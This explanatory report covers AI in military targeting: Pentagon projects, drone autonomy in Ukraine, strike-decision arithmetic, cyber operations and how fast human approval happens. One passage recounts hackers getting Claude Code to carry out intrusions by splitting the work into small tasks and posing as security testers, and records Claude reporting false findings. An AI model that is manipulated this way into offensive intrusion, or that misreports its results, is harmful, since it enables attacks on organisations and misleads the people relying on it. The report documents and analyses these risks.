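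The US Air Force tested software for this job in 2025, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). According to the Air Force's *DAF Battle Network as lethal as ever says C3BM leader*, one experiment at an operations centre in Las Vegas aimed to design small AI programs that help operators find the best available weapon for a target they have already identified.

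Air Force officials said the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and offered about thirty times as many options as teams working without it. But Major General Robert Claude, who led the work, told reporters that not all of those options were viable. The Air Force later reported that 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable. Human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

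Those figures somewhat overstate the machines' advantage, because they compare the best program with people in general. They also leave out the time needed to check the plans. If an officer spends one minute on each of thirty options, the ten-second answer takes half an hour to review, and if 97 per cent of the plans are viable, about one of the thirty won't work. Skipping the review saves that half hour but leaves the bad plan in the list. The operators in the weapon-matching task also started with the target already identified, so a viable plan can still be one for hitting something that nobody should hit.

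### The Pentagon's AI strategy, Agent Network and Swarm Forge

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026. Two of them bear directly on the choice of a response. Agent Network is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Swarm Forge is a competition in which elite military units and technology companies work together to find, test and spread new ways of fighting with and against AI. Each project had six months to give a first demonstration, and its leaders must report monthly on how fast they are deploying their products.

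Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without estimating either risk. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The newest commercial AI models are to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. That rule makes it harder to find out how reliable the forecasts are, because a record of forecasts and outcomes applies only to the model that made them, and a unit that changes models every few months has to keep starting a new record.

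The strategy also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of an AI model. The law firm Holland & Knight expects this to conflict with the safety limits that companies build into their commercial products (*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the accompanying reorganisation looked good on paper but that he remained "cynical about execution" (*Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*).

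Agent Network met its deadline two weeks early. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced its launch with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, and named Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, as suppliers. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says they do not select or strike targets on their own. MeriTalk lists "predictive targeting" and operational planning among the planned uses. If the agents work as described, they will use forecasts to propose attacks and a person will decide whether to carry them out, although the January phrase about executing the kill chain would allow more than that.

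Outsiders disagree about how capable the agents are. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each word it produces, so some tasks are too complex for it to do correctly. This objection is weak because agents can work through a problem in many steps and hand the calculations to ordinary software. A Pentagon intelligence security official raised a more serious objection, telling Defense One that keeping track of how each agent performs is a major challenge. Many offices are now building their own agents, and governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

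In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is in charge of these projects, the "Super Intelligence Office". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's existing programmes continue. Swarm Forge is harder to assess because the office's website lists it with the same one-sentence description as in January. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* treats it as a drone swarm project, but the strategy's description of it does not mention drones. Neither project has known public results on how good its plans or tactics are.

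The command that might use them is also unfinished. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials were still setting deadlines for it two months after Hegseth proposed it.

### Staffs built around AI agents

If agents write the plans, a headquarters needs fewer people, and those people do different work. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes three ways to organise such a headquarters. Each would replace a staff system that has changed little since Napoleon.

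| Design | How it works | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each staff section, such as intelligence or logistics, keeps a few people and gets its own agent; the agents pass results to one another | The links between agents break, or human checks slow the flow |
| Relational | Teams of agents write competing plans within seconds, and the commander chooses among them | The commander lacks the experience to ask the right questions |
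| Adaptive | A small staff guides a planning agent, and other agents keep correcting its plans as conditions change | Officers cannot audit the agents' advice or take over if networks fail |

Jensen and Strohmeyer considered the designs in three campaigns drawn from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing. Jensen, a professor and US Army reserve officer, wrote in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) that the adaptive staff "outperformed alternatives in each case".

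The researchers produced the scores by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to evaluate each design against the campaigns. Experienced officers helped to develop and criticise the designs in three workshops, but no adaptive staff fought a wargame against a conventional one. The result is therefore a shared assessment by three language models of written descriptions, and models with similar training data may be biased towards the same kind of description. The study also had interested backers, as Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. The Pentagon's AI office supported it, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, the company behind the Thunderforge planning project.

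Their argument for smaller headquarters doesn't depend on those scores. Russian command posts in Ukraine have been easy to find and hit, and a staff of twenty is easier to hide than one of several hundred. Jensen also warns that many users without proper training rely on a model instead of thinking critically. A small staff has fewer people to notice when this happens.

One of the study's examples illustrates the problem of acting on a forecast. A commander with a relational staff asks one team of agents to plan the defence of an area and another to plan a pre-emptive "spoiling attack" with artillery and missiles. Both plans arrive within seconds, in the same format. The study places this choice on a battlefield, but if the defender in the border example launched the spoiling attack, it would start a war.

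### How sure to be before striking

Suppose for the moment that the defender can only wait or strike the bridging trucks. Waiting costs nothing if the southern attack never comes, and costs L if it does. Striking first reduces the loss from an attack to F, which includes whatever the enemy does in return. Striking when no southern attack was coming costs W. If *p* is the probability of the attack, the average losses are:

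waiting: *p*L

striking: *p*F + (1 − *p*)W.

Striking is better when *p*F + (1 − *p*)W is less than *p*L. Moving the terms with *p* to one side turns this into W < *p*(W + L − F), which gives the threshold:

strike if *p* > W / (W + L − F).

A justified strike reduces the loss by L − F, and a mistaken one causes a loss of W. With L = 100 and F = 40, the reduction is 60. If W = 240, the threshold is 240/300, or 0.8. If W = 60, it is 60/120, or 0.5.

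The earlier forecast put the probability of a southern attack at 62 per cent. A northern attack counts as a "no" here, because burning the bridging trucks would not stop it. At 62 per cent, the software recommends a strike if W is below about 98 and waiting if W is above that. With the same sensors, forecast and enemy, it therefore recommends a strike when W is 60 and waiting when W is 240.

W, the harm done by a mistaken attack, includes the deaths of soldiers who were about to go home, harm to civilians near the road, the loss of allies' support, and the war that may follow. No sensor can measure it, so the estimate depends on what planners count. Those who count only their own side's immediate losses will arrive at a much lower figure than those who also count enemy conscripts and a war that would not otherwise have happened. Both groups could use identical software and believe they were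 following the evidence. Whoever sets W decides how many mistaken attacks are acceptable for each real one prevented. That is a moral and political decision, even if W is a default value in a contractor's settings file.

Fear of the attack, by contrast, lowers the threshold for striking. If a government believes that a successful invasion would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for W = 240 falls from 0.8 to 0.2. At a forecast just above 20 per cent, nearly four out of five strikes would hit an enemy who was not going to attack. By this arithmetic, a government convinced that it faces destruction can justify striking on very weak evidence. The calculation leaves out the legal limits on striking first and the possibility that the enemy is making the same calculation.

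The formula also relies on *p* being correct. Allowing for the possibility that the bridges are a decoy lowers the forecast in the earlier example from 62 to 37 per cent, below both thresholds. If the forecast is uncalibrated, even a carefully chosen W can lead to the wrong decision.

### Responses that the defender can take back

Real defenders have more than two options. Suppose the defender can bring up a second battalion from the interior to guard the southern road, leaving the first reserve where it is. The move brings a loss of 5 whether or not the attack comes, but reduces the loss from an attack to 60. With a 62 per cent chance of attack, the average loss is 5 + 0.62 × 60, or 42.2.

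The defender can also look again. Suppose a drone can check for a sign, such as engineers clearing the river bank, that would be present 90 per cent of the time before a southern attack and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. If the drone finds the sign, the probability of an attack rises from 62 to 88 per cent, above both thresholds, and the defender strikes. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 17 per cent, below both, and the defender waits.

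| Response to a 62 per cent forecast | Average loss if W = 60 | Average loss if W = 240 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wait | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Strike now | 47.6 | 116.0 |
| Bring up a second battalion | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Look again, then strike or wait | 33.1 | 46.8 |

Both new responses are better than either waiting or striking immediately, whichever value of W the defender uses. The option of moving the second battalion also raises the probability needed to justify an immediate strike, to 69 per cent if W = 60 and 90 per cent if W = 240. A planning program that compares only "strike" with "wait" will therefore recommend some strikes that it would reject if it considered more options.

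These responses also carry risks. The enemy may misread the second battalion's arrival, and the trucks may reach the river during a second look. In this example, with W at 60, looking again is still better than striking at once unless the delay makes the later strike so much less effective that F rises from 40 to more than 66. There is usually time for a second look when a brigade needs hours to bring up its bridges.

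## Carrying out the attack with robots and cyber operations

If a second look confirms the forecast and the defender decides to strike, its drones have to cross hostile ground, find the bridging trucks and hit them while the brigade jams the drones' radio links. The defender can also hack the computers that handle the brigade's fuel orders. Machines already do much of the work in both kinds of attack, but some tasks are much harder to automate than others.

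### What a drone can do without its pilot

The pilot of a small attack drone normally watches its video and sends steering commands back by radio. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission needs three to six people to hit one target with one such drone, since the crew also has to watch for jamming, prepare the explosive and approve the attack. Jamming, a hill or the curve of the Earth can break the radio link, and most drones then crash or drift away. Engineers have responded by moving parts of the pilot's job into the drone.

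Navigation is the easiest function to move onto the drone. Drones usually get their position from satellite signals, which are so faint at ground level that a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. A drone can instead estimate its position by tracking its own movements, but small errors accumulate. If it drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown, it is 600 metres off after 30 kilometres. Software can correct the drift by matching the camera's view to stored satellite pictures, as long as the ground still looks like the pictures.

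Small drones have little time to search. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and sees a strip 200 metres wide covers 12 square kilometres in an hour, but a small quadcopter's battery may last only half an hour, including the flight out, so it can search a stretch of road but not a whole district. A ten-minute-old sighting of the bridging trucks is therefore far more useful than an hour-old one, because the trucks have had less time to move.

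Target recognition on a drone works like the classification described earlier but runs on a smaller computer. A larger model can distinguish more types of vehicles, but it needs heavier hardware and more electricity, which shortens the flight.

In terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software keeps it in the centre of the picture until impact. This helps most in the last few hundred metres, where the drone drops behind trees and hills that block its signal and comes closest to any jammer on the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. A person still chooses the target, but the lock can slip to a neighbouring vehicle, and nobody can call the drone off if the link is lost.

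Drones in a swarm also have to divide the targets among themselves. In one common method, a kind of auction, each drone calculates how much time or battery charge it would need to attack each target, and the drone that needs the least takes the job. The drones have to exchange messages to do this. If six drones lose contact and each picks one of six trucks at random, they will on average attack about four of the trucks and miss the other two.

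| Task | Jamming | Lost link to the operator | Limited power | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Blocks or falsifies satellite positions | The drone can follow its planned route but gets no new one | Leaves no reserve for a detour | Wind adds drift; fog and fresh snow spoil picture matching |
| Search | A false position sends the drone to the wrong area | Nobody sees what the drone finds | Shrinks the area it can cover | Cloud and rain shorten the camera's range |
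| Target recognition | Little direct effect if the software is on board | Nobody checks the label | Limits the size of the model | Images differ from the training data |
| Final approach | Stops a hand-flown drone; has little effect after lock-on | Nobody can call off the attack | A nearly empty battery rules out a second attempt | Gusts, glare and fog can break the lock |
| Dividing tasks in a swarm | Blocks messages between drones | The swarm can continue if its internal links survive | Drones drop out and others must take over their targets | Wind scatters the drones out of radio range |

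Drones can also withstand jamming without autonomy. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them. A jammer can't affect the signal in the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break, but it solves the jamming problem for short flights.

### What the war in Ukraine shows

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (February 2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small, hand-flown attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the crew and the part of the front.

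The most widely quoted success rates for terminal guidance come from a March 2025 report on Ukraine's use of AI in warfare by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS. Bondar put the rate at 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent for drones that steer themselves to the target. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew needs an average of nearly seven manually controlled drones per hit, compared with about 1.3 self-steering ones.

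These estimates do not come from a controlled trial. Crews may save the better drones for clearer targets, which would make the software look more effective than it is. And if hand-flown drones succeed 30 per cent of the time, the middle of the range that Watling and Reynolds' figures imply, the software multiplies the success rate by two and a half instead of five. That would still be a large gain from a small computer and a camera.

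Terminal guidance is also being used outside experiments. Auterion said in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones launched from lorries, and said that drones that lost their signal had then followed a planned route under software control. By 2026 Ukrainian forces were routinely using target recognition and navigation aids, according to CSIS.

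In all these cases a person picks the target, or at least the type of aircraft or vehicle to attack at a known place. There is less evidence for drones that choose their own targets, and most of it concerns one Russian model, the V2U. Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined captured V2Us and said in June 2025 that the drone searches for and selects targets by itself, using a commercially available AI computer. It also said Russia was flying the V2U in the Sumy region. If that is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon system in the ordinary sense.

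CSIS's two descriptions of the V2U are hard to reconcile. It writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia is the closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both can be true only if they refer to different standards. A drone can find a vehicle and dive on it without meeting the paper's stricter standard, which requires it to take a goal, plan a route, navigate without satellites, identify the target and decide how best to strike it. CSIS gives no figure for how often the V2U picks the right vehicle, so the drone's deployment shows only that Russia is willing to use such a weapon.

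Small drone swarms have already been used in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with one drone to scout and two to drop bombs. Soldiers set the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike and adjusted if one ran low on battery. Swarmer had tested the software with up to 25 drones. The drones do divide the work among themselves, but coordinating three over one position is much easier than coordinating hundreds against a brigade that returns fire.

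### Why CSIS puts the software before the drone

Bondar and Matt Mande argue in their 2026 CSIS paper that the important autonomy now lies in the software that coordinates drones, partly because so many drones are in use. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands a month, of around 400 types. Somebody has to know whose drone is where, keep it from colliding with others, and send the nearest suitable one to each target.

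Ukraine uses Delta, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Russian military writers have called Delta a Ukrainian advantage, and Moscow is building an equivalent called Svod. Russian drone units already use Glaz/Groza, software that civilians developed.

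The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets by itself. The software that selects a target can be separate from the drone or missile that strikes it, although most people read the definition as describing the drone or missile. For example, coordinating software could pick out an enemy's bridging trucks and send their coordinates to a simple drone, which flies there and explodes. An inspector who examined only the drone would find no autonomous weapon, even though no person had chosen the target.

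Bondar and Mande therefore want the definition to cover any software that selects and engages targets, whether it runs inside a munition or directs munitions from elsewhere. They timed the proposal to coincide with the Pentagon's revision of the directive. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

This argument is sound, and it matters more for a predictive hunter-killer system than for any single drone, because the forecast enters through the coordinating software. However, one passage is too broad, since it would cover any military software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. The paper's own test of selecting and engaging targets is easier to apply.

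The claim that software will decide the next war is also less well supported than the point about definitions. CSIS compares the advantage of building such software first to that of building the first nuclear weapon, but Russia began work on Svod after seeing what Delta could do, which suggests that rivals can follow quickly. Delta also does not yet decide whether to strike, since a commander typically still approves each strike.

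The United States has more money than Ukraine but no single equivalent of Delta. CSIS describes the Maven Smart System as a shared picture for intelligence and targeting that was not built to plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time. The Army, Navy and Air Force are each building their own networks, and drone makers supply control software for their own products. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs the Pentagon's main drone office, recently visited a special forces group that was operating six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills.

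### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and its budget

Marks's office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), took over from Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) blames Replicator's troubles on stalled progress, inconsistent funding and the lack of a permanent home. In DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), a Senate staff member said the programme bought drones, but nobody had worked out how to turn them into usable forces for commanders.

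DAWG received about $226 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The Trump administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. This might be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the headline figure covers all unmanned efforts, including purchases, maintenance and training, so it is not a budget for autonomy research. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* cites a budget analyst who said that $53.6 billion of the total would be spread over five years, which comes to less than $11 billion a year.

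That $53.6 billion also depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Only $1 billion is in the ordinary defence budget, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). By late November the bill looked unlikely to pass. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for it.

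The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers a partial substitute of an additional $3 billion in ordinary funding, spread across the armed services. If Congress passes that on top of the $1 billion, DAWG would have about $4 billion, nearly 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7 per cent of the request.

Marks told a conference that DAWG would lose momentum if it got no funding, and argued that the United States is on the losing side when a $100,000 drone can attack a $2 billion ship. He would not describe DAWG's systems because they are all classified. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the money would go to drones that choose targets or software that directs them, rather than to ordinary piloted drones.

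### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, meaning a command beneath an existing one. *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) discusses where it might have been placed. On 30 September Hegseth announced a bigger command, which is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and to both buy and use robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon aims to establish it on 1 October 2027.

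Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing the way under Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Agincourt's leaders issued the memo of 30 November that set deadlines for the command. Each armed service will also create its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Southern Command set up a separate Autonomous Warfare Command for Latin America in April, and the two are easy to confuse because their names are similar.

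Congress has to authorise and fund the new command. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would permit a four-star "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command" with special authority to test equipment and limited authority to buy it. The provision takes effect only if both chambers pass it. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage is doubtful.

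The United States rarely creates new commands. It has 11 combatant commands, and the most recent, Space Command, dates from 2019, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Hegseth's plan for the new command is a serious commitment to robots, but its published aims concern buying and adapting them quickly, not forecasting an enemy's moves. Swarm Forge, the Pentagon's separate competition for new AI tactics, may supply some of the command's methods.

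### From MonsterMind to AI agents

Automatic defence has been normal in computer networks for decades. A firewall can block traffic within milliseconds if it matches a known attack, and nobody expects a person to approve each decision. If the firewall blocks traffic by mistake, a harmless message fails to arrive.

In an August 2014 *Wired* article by James Bamford, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), said the agency was developing software called MonsterMind that would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack, block it, and fire back with no human involvement. To spot attacks, it would have had to analyse nearly all the traffic entering the United States, which Snowden objected to on privacy grounds. He also warned that an attacker in China could route an attack through Russia, so the software might retaliate against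 a Russian hospital.

The account of MonsterMind rests on Snowden's word, and the NSA has not confirmed it. Whether or not anybody finished the system, it shows why firing back is a much bigger step than blocking an attack. A mistaken counterattack damages somebody else's computers and can escalate a crisis.

Two years later, DARPA showed publicly that machines could find and fix software flaws by themselves. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computers received programs they had never seen. Without human help, each had to find the flaws, repair its own copies, and prove that it could exploit the flaws in its opponents' copies. The company ForAllSecure received $2 million for the winning machine, Mayhem, which then finished last in a hacking contest against 14 human teams.

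The programs ran on a stripped-down operating system built for the contest, which made the task far simpler than attacking a real network. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software and let competitors use large language models. The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. Each task cost about $152 on average.

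An attacker can use the same skill shown in that defensive contest to find a way in. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. The hackers split the operation into small tasks and pretended to be doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign. The group got into only a few of its targets. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its claims.

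Although this was espionage and the hackers chose the targets, it shows that an agent can do most of the steps between choosing a network and copying data out of it. Models have since become much better at this kind of work, so the share of it that agents did in 2025, and their failures then, are a poor guide to their limits in late 2026. Military interest has also grown. Defense One reported in September 2026 that Russia was adapting American-built AI for attack drones and cyberattack bots.

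### How a cyber attack differs from a drone strike

A drone can attack a truck that was first spotted only hours earlier, but a cyber attack usually needs a way into the particular network, which the attacker may have to find months or years ahead. In February 2024, US agencies reported that hackers they linked to China had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. AI agents may shorten the preparation, but they would still need a way in, which is harder to find if an enemy brigade's most important computers have no outside connection.

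Prepared access can also stop working suddenly. If the brigade replaces its fuel software or changes its passwords, a cyber weapon that worked the day before may fail, and the defender may not find out until it tries to use it. Stored drones also age, but a routine update by the enemy doesn't make them useless overnight.

The effects of a cyber attack can spread much further than those of an explosion. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive software, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. Within hours it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and it caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. A program that stops the brigade's fuel orders might spread to a supplier that also serves hospitals.

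It is also hard to know who carried out a cyber attack. Investigators look at the servers used, the intruder's working hours, the language settings of the tools, and any code the tools share with earlier attacks, but an intruder can fake all of these. The software that disrupted computers at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that one of the most convincing traces was forged, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

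Evidence is much easier to forge on a network than on a road. A commander who wants to fake several signs of a southern attack has to send real trucks and soldiers, but an intruder can fake several kinds of digital evidence in an afternoon. If one forger planted all of it, several matching clues are no stronger evidence than one, as with sensors that share a flaw.

Governments often identify attackers correctly, partly by combining technical traces with evidence from informants, intercepted messages and spying on the suspects' networks. This takes time, so software that has to respond within seconds has little beyond the technical traces, which are the easiest evidence to fake.

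### A disrupted network and a drone strike

In the border example, the defender might combine the two kinds of attack as follows. Its hackers gained access to the brigade's fuel orders weeks ago. At 02:20 they block the orders, and the column on the southern road, including the bridging trucks, halts to wait for fuel. When a group of drones reaches the road at 02:30, the trucks are stationary near their last reported position, so the drones have less ground to search and an easier final approach.

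The drones have to strike soon after the disruption, because the brigade's staff can send new orders by telephone once they notice the fault. The intrusion may also fail. Suppose the disruption works 60 per cent of the time, and the drones succeed in 75 per cent of attacks on halted trucks and 40 per cent of attacks on moving ones. The plan's chance of success is then 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 40, or 61 per cent. A planner who assumed the disruption would work would overestimate that chance at 75 per cent.

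Blocking the orders has another drawback that a drone strike does not. The fuel computers are one of the sources for the forecast, and once the brigade discovers the intrusion and closes it, the defender loses that source just when it needs to know whether the attack is still coming. The defender's own action can also cause errors in the forecast. The prediction software might classify a halted column as a change of plan unless its input includes the fact that the defender caused the halt.

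Armed forces have already combined cyber attacks with conventional ones. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military also used. The attack also cut off remote contact with some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia in May. How much the outage hampered Ukraine's defence is disputed.

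A later case fits the brigade example better, though its timing is less certain. The security company Mandiant found that Russian hackers had been inside a Ukrainian electricity operator's systems since about June 2022. On 10 October they cut power at a substation as Russia launched missiles at infrastructure across Ukraine. Mandiant could not establish whether the hackers and the missile forces had coordinated. In both cases people spent a long time preparing the attack, and neither attack depended on a machine's forecast of what Ukraine would do.

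| Link in the combined attack | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gaining access to a network long before using it | Demonstrated repeatedly |
| Timing a network disruption to a conventional attack | Demonstrated in Ukraine in 2022, with people in charge |
| An AI agent carrying out most of an intrusion | Demonstrated in espionage in 2025, with people choosing targets |
| A drone finishing an attack on a target that a person marked | In wide use in Ukraine |
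| A few drones dividing an attack among themselves | Used in combat, typically in groups of three |
| A drone choosing its own target | Reported for Russia's V2U; CSIS gives no accuracy figure |
| One system directing both the intrusion and the drones on a forecast | No known public demonstration |

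## Speed, and what remains of human approval

The combined attack on the bridging trucks works only if the drones arrive while the column is still waiting for fuel. Many targets are exposed for only a few minutes, so armed forces want to shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it. Software has already removed much of the delay from some steps, so an officer's approval takes up a larger share of the time that remains.

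### A twenty-minute strike

A strike has five steps that take time: collecting data, processing it into a target, deciding whether to attack, sending the order, and reaching the target. Suppose a drone needs 5 minutes to search the southern road and film the trucks. Analysts then need 8 minutes to identify them, an officer needs 4 minutes to decide, and an armed drone needs 3 minutes to fly there. Sending the order takes a second or two if nobody is jamming the network, so the total is about 20 minutes.

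If software does the analysts' work in 10 seconds, that step becomes 48 times faster, but the strike still takes just over 12 minutes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/48) ≈ 1.64.

Even instant processing would raise the overall speedup to only 1.67. The officer's share of the total time would grow from 20 to 33 per cent, although the officer would take no longer than before.

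| Step | Analysts identify the trucks | Software identifies them | Software, officer decides during the flight | Software, no human decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Collecting | 5:00 | 5:00 | 5:00 | 5:00 |
| Processing | 8:00 | 0:10 | 0:10 | 0:10 |
| Deciding | 4:00 | 4:00 | 4:00 | 0:00 |
| Flying | 3:00 | 3:00 | during the decision | 3:00 |
| Total | 20:00 | 12:10 | 9:10 | 8:10 |
| Distance a truck at 30 km/h covers between filming and strike | 7.5 km | 3.6 km | 2.1 km | 1.6 km |

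There is pressure to remove the officer's decision because it is the easiest remaining delay to cut. A faster search needs more drones and a faster flight needs a faster weapon, and both cost money. Removing the four minutes the officer takes to decide requires only a change in the software's settings. A commander who would never abolish approval may still push to shorten it from four minutes to two, and later to shorten it again.

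Launching the armed drone before the officer has decided saves three of those four minutes and still leaves the decision to a person. The drawbacks are that the radio link must still work when the decision comes, and that an officer may find it harder to refuse when a weapon is already circling over the target. But a planner who compares only the second and last columns will overstate how much time human approval adds.

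Prediction also weakens the argument that human approval takes too long. If a system forecasts the southern attack five hours ahead, an officer who takes four minutes to decide uses little more than 1 per cent of the warning time. The delay matters mainly when the forecast comes late or the target is moving.

### Missile defence, networks and ground attack

A crew defending a ship against a missile does not have four minutes. The Phalanx gun starts tracking threats about two miles out, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about 11 seconds, and one flying three times as fast needs less than four. Waiting for approval at that point would probably let the missile hit the ship, so the crew makes its decision earlier, when it switches the gun to automatic mode.

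Some attacks on computer networks are as fast. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Software that blocks suspicious traffic has to act before anybody can read an alert, but an operator can undo a mistaken block afterwards. The same reasoning does not extend to automatic counterattacks, which Snowden said MonsterMind would launch.

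In most cases, neither justification applies to a ground attack. The bridging trucks are not about to hit anyone, civilians use the same road, and nobody can undo the strike. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds a technical difference. Older air-defence systems followed rules that engineers had written for a narrow set of conditions. Developers now train the software instead, and its behaviour is hard to predict in conditions unlike its training data. The long record of automatic defence at sea is therefore weak evidence of how an automatic system would behave when attacking targets in a town.

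### How fast the exercises were

The best-known speed figure comes from Project Convergence, a 2020 US Army exercise in the Arizona desert. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Army officials claimed to have cut the "sensor to shooter" time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, depending on the quality of the network. They measured from the collection of data to the order to engage, which leaves out the search beforehand and the flight afterward. Those two steps take 8 of the worked example's 20 minutes.

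It does include the human decision, which must therefore have taken less than 20 seconds. An official told Federal News Network that the operator joined the process only where the rules required a person, touched an icon, looked at a thumbnail image, and either classified the object as a threat or left it as unknown. The Army had reduced what it called the operator's "touch time". The operator was still in the loop, but had seen almost nothing of how the machine produced its result.

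The U.S. Army's *The most important thing the Army is doing* quotes Brigadier General Ross Coffman, one of the exercise's leaders, as saying "we came here to increase the speed of information". By his account, the event was not a test of precision fire. Roque (2020), who watched the exercise for the defence publication Janes, reported multiple misfires. The 20-second figure is good evidence that data can move quickly between machines, but little evidence of whether the weapons hit the right targets.

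At a CSIS event published as *Project Convergence*, a speaker gave another baseline, an average of about 14 minutes from seeing a target to putting rounds on it at the Army's National Training Center. The speaker said this was "down to seconds" after the 2021 exercise. An artillery shell can take most of a minute to fly 15 kilometres, so the figure in seconds probably leaves out the flight time that the 14 minutes includes.

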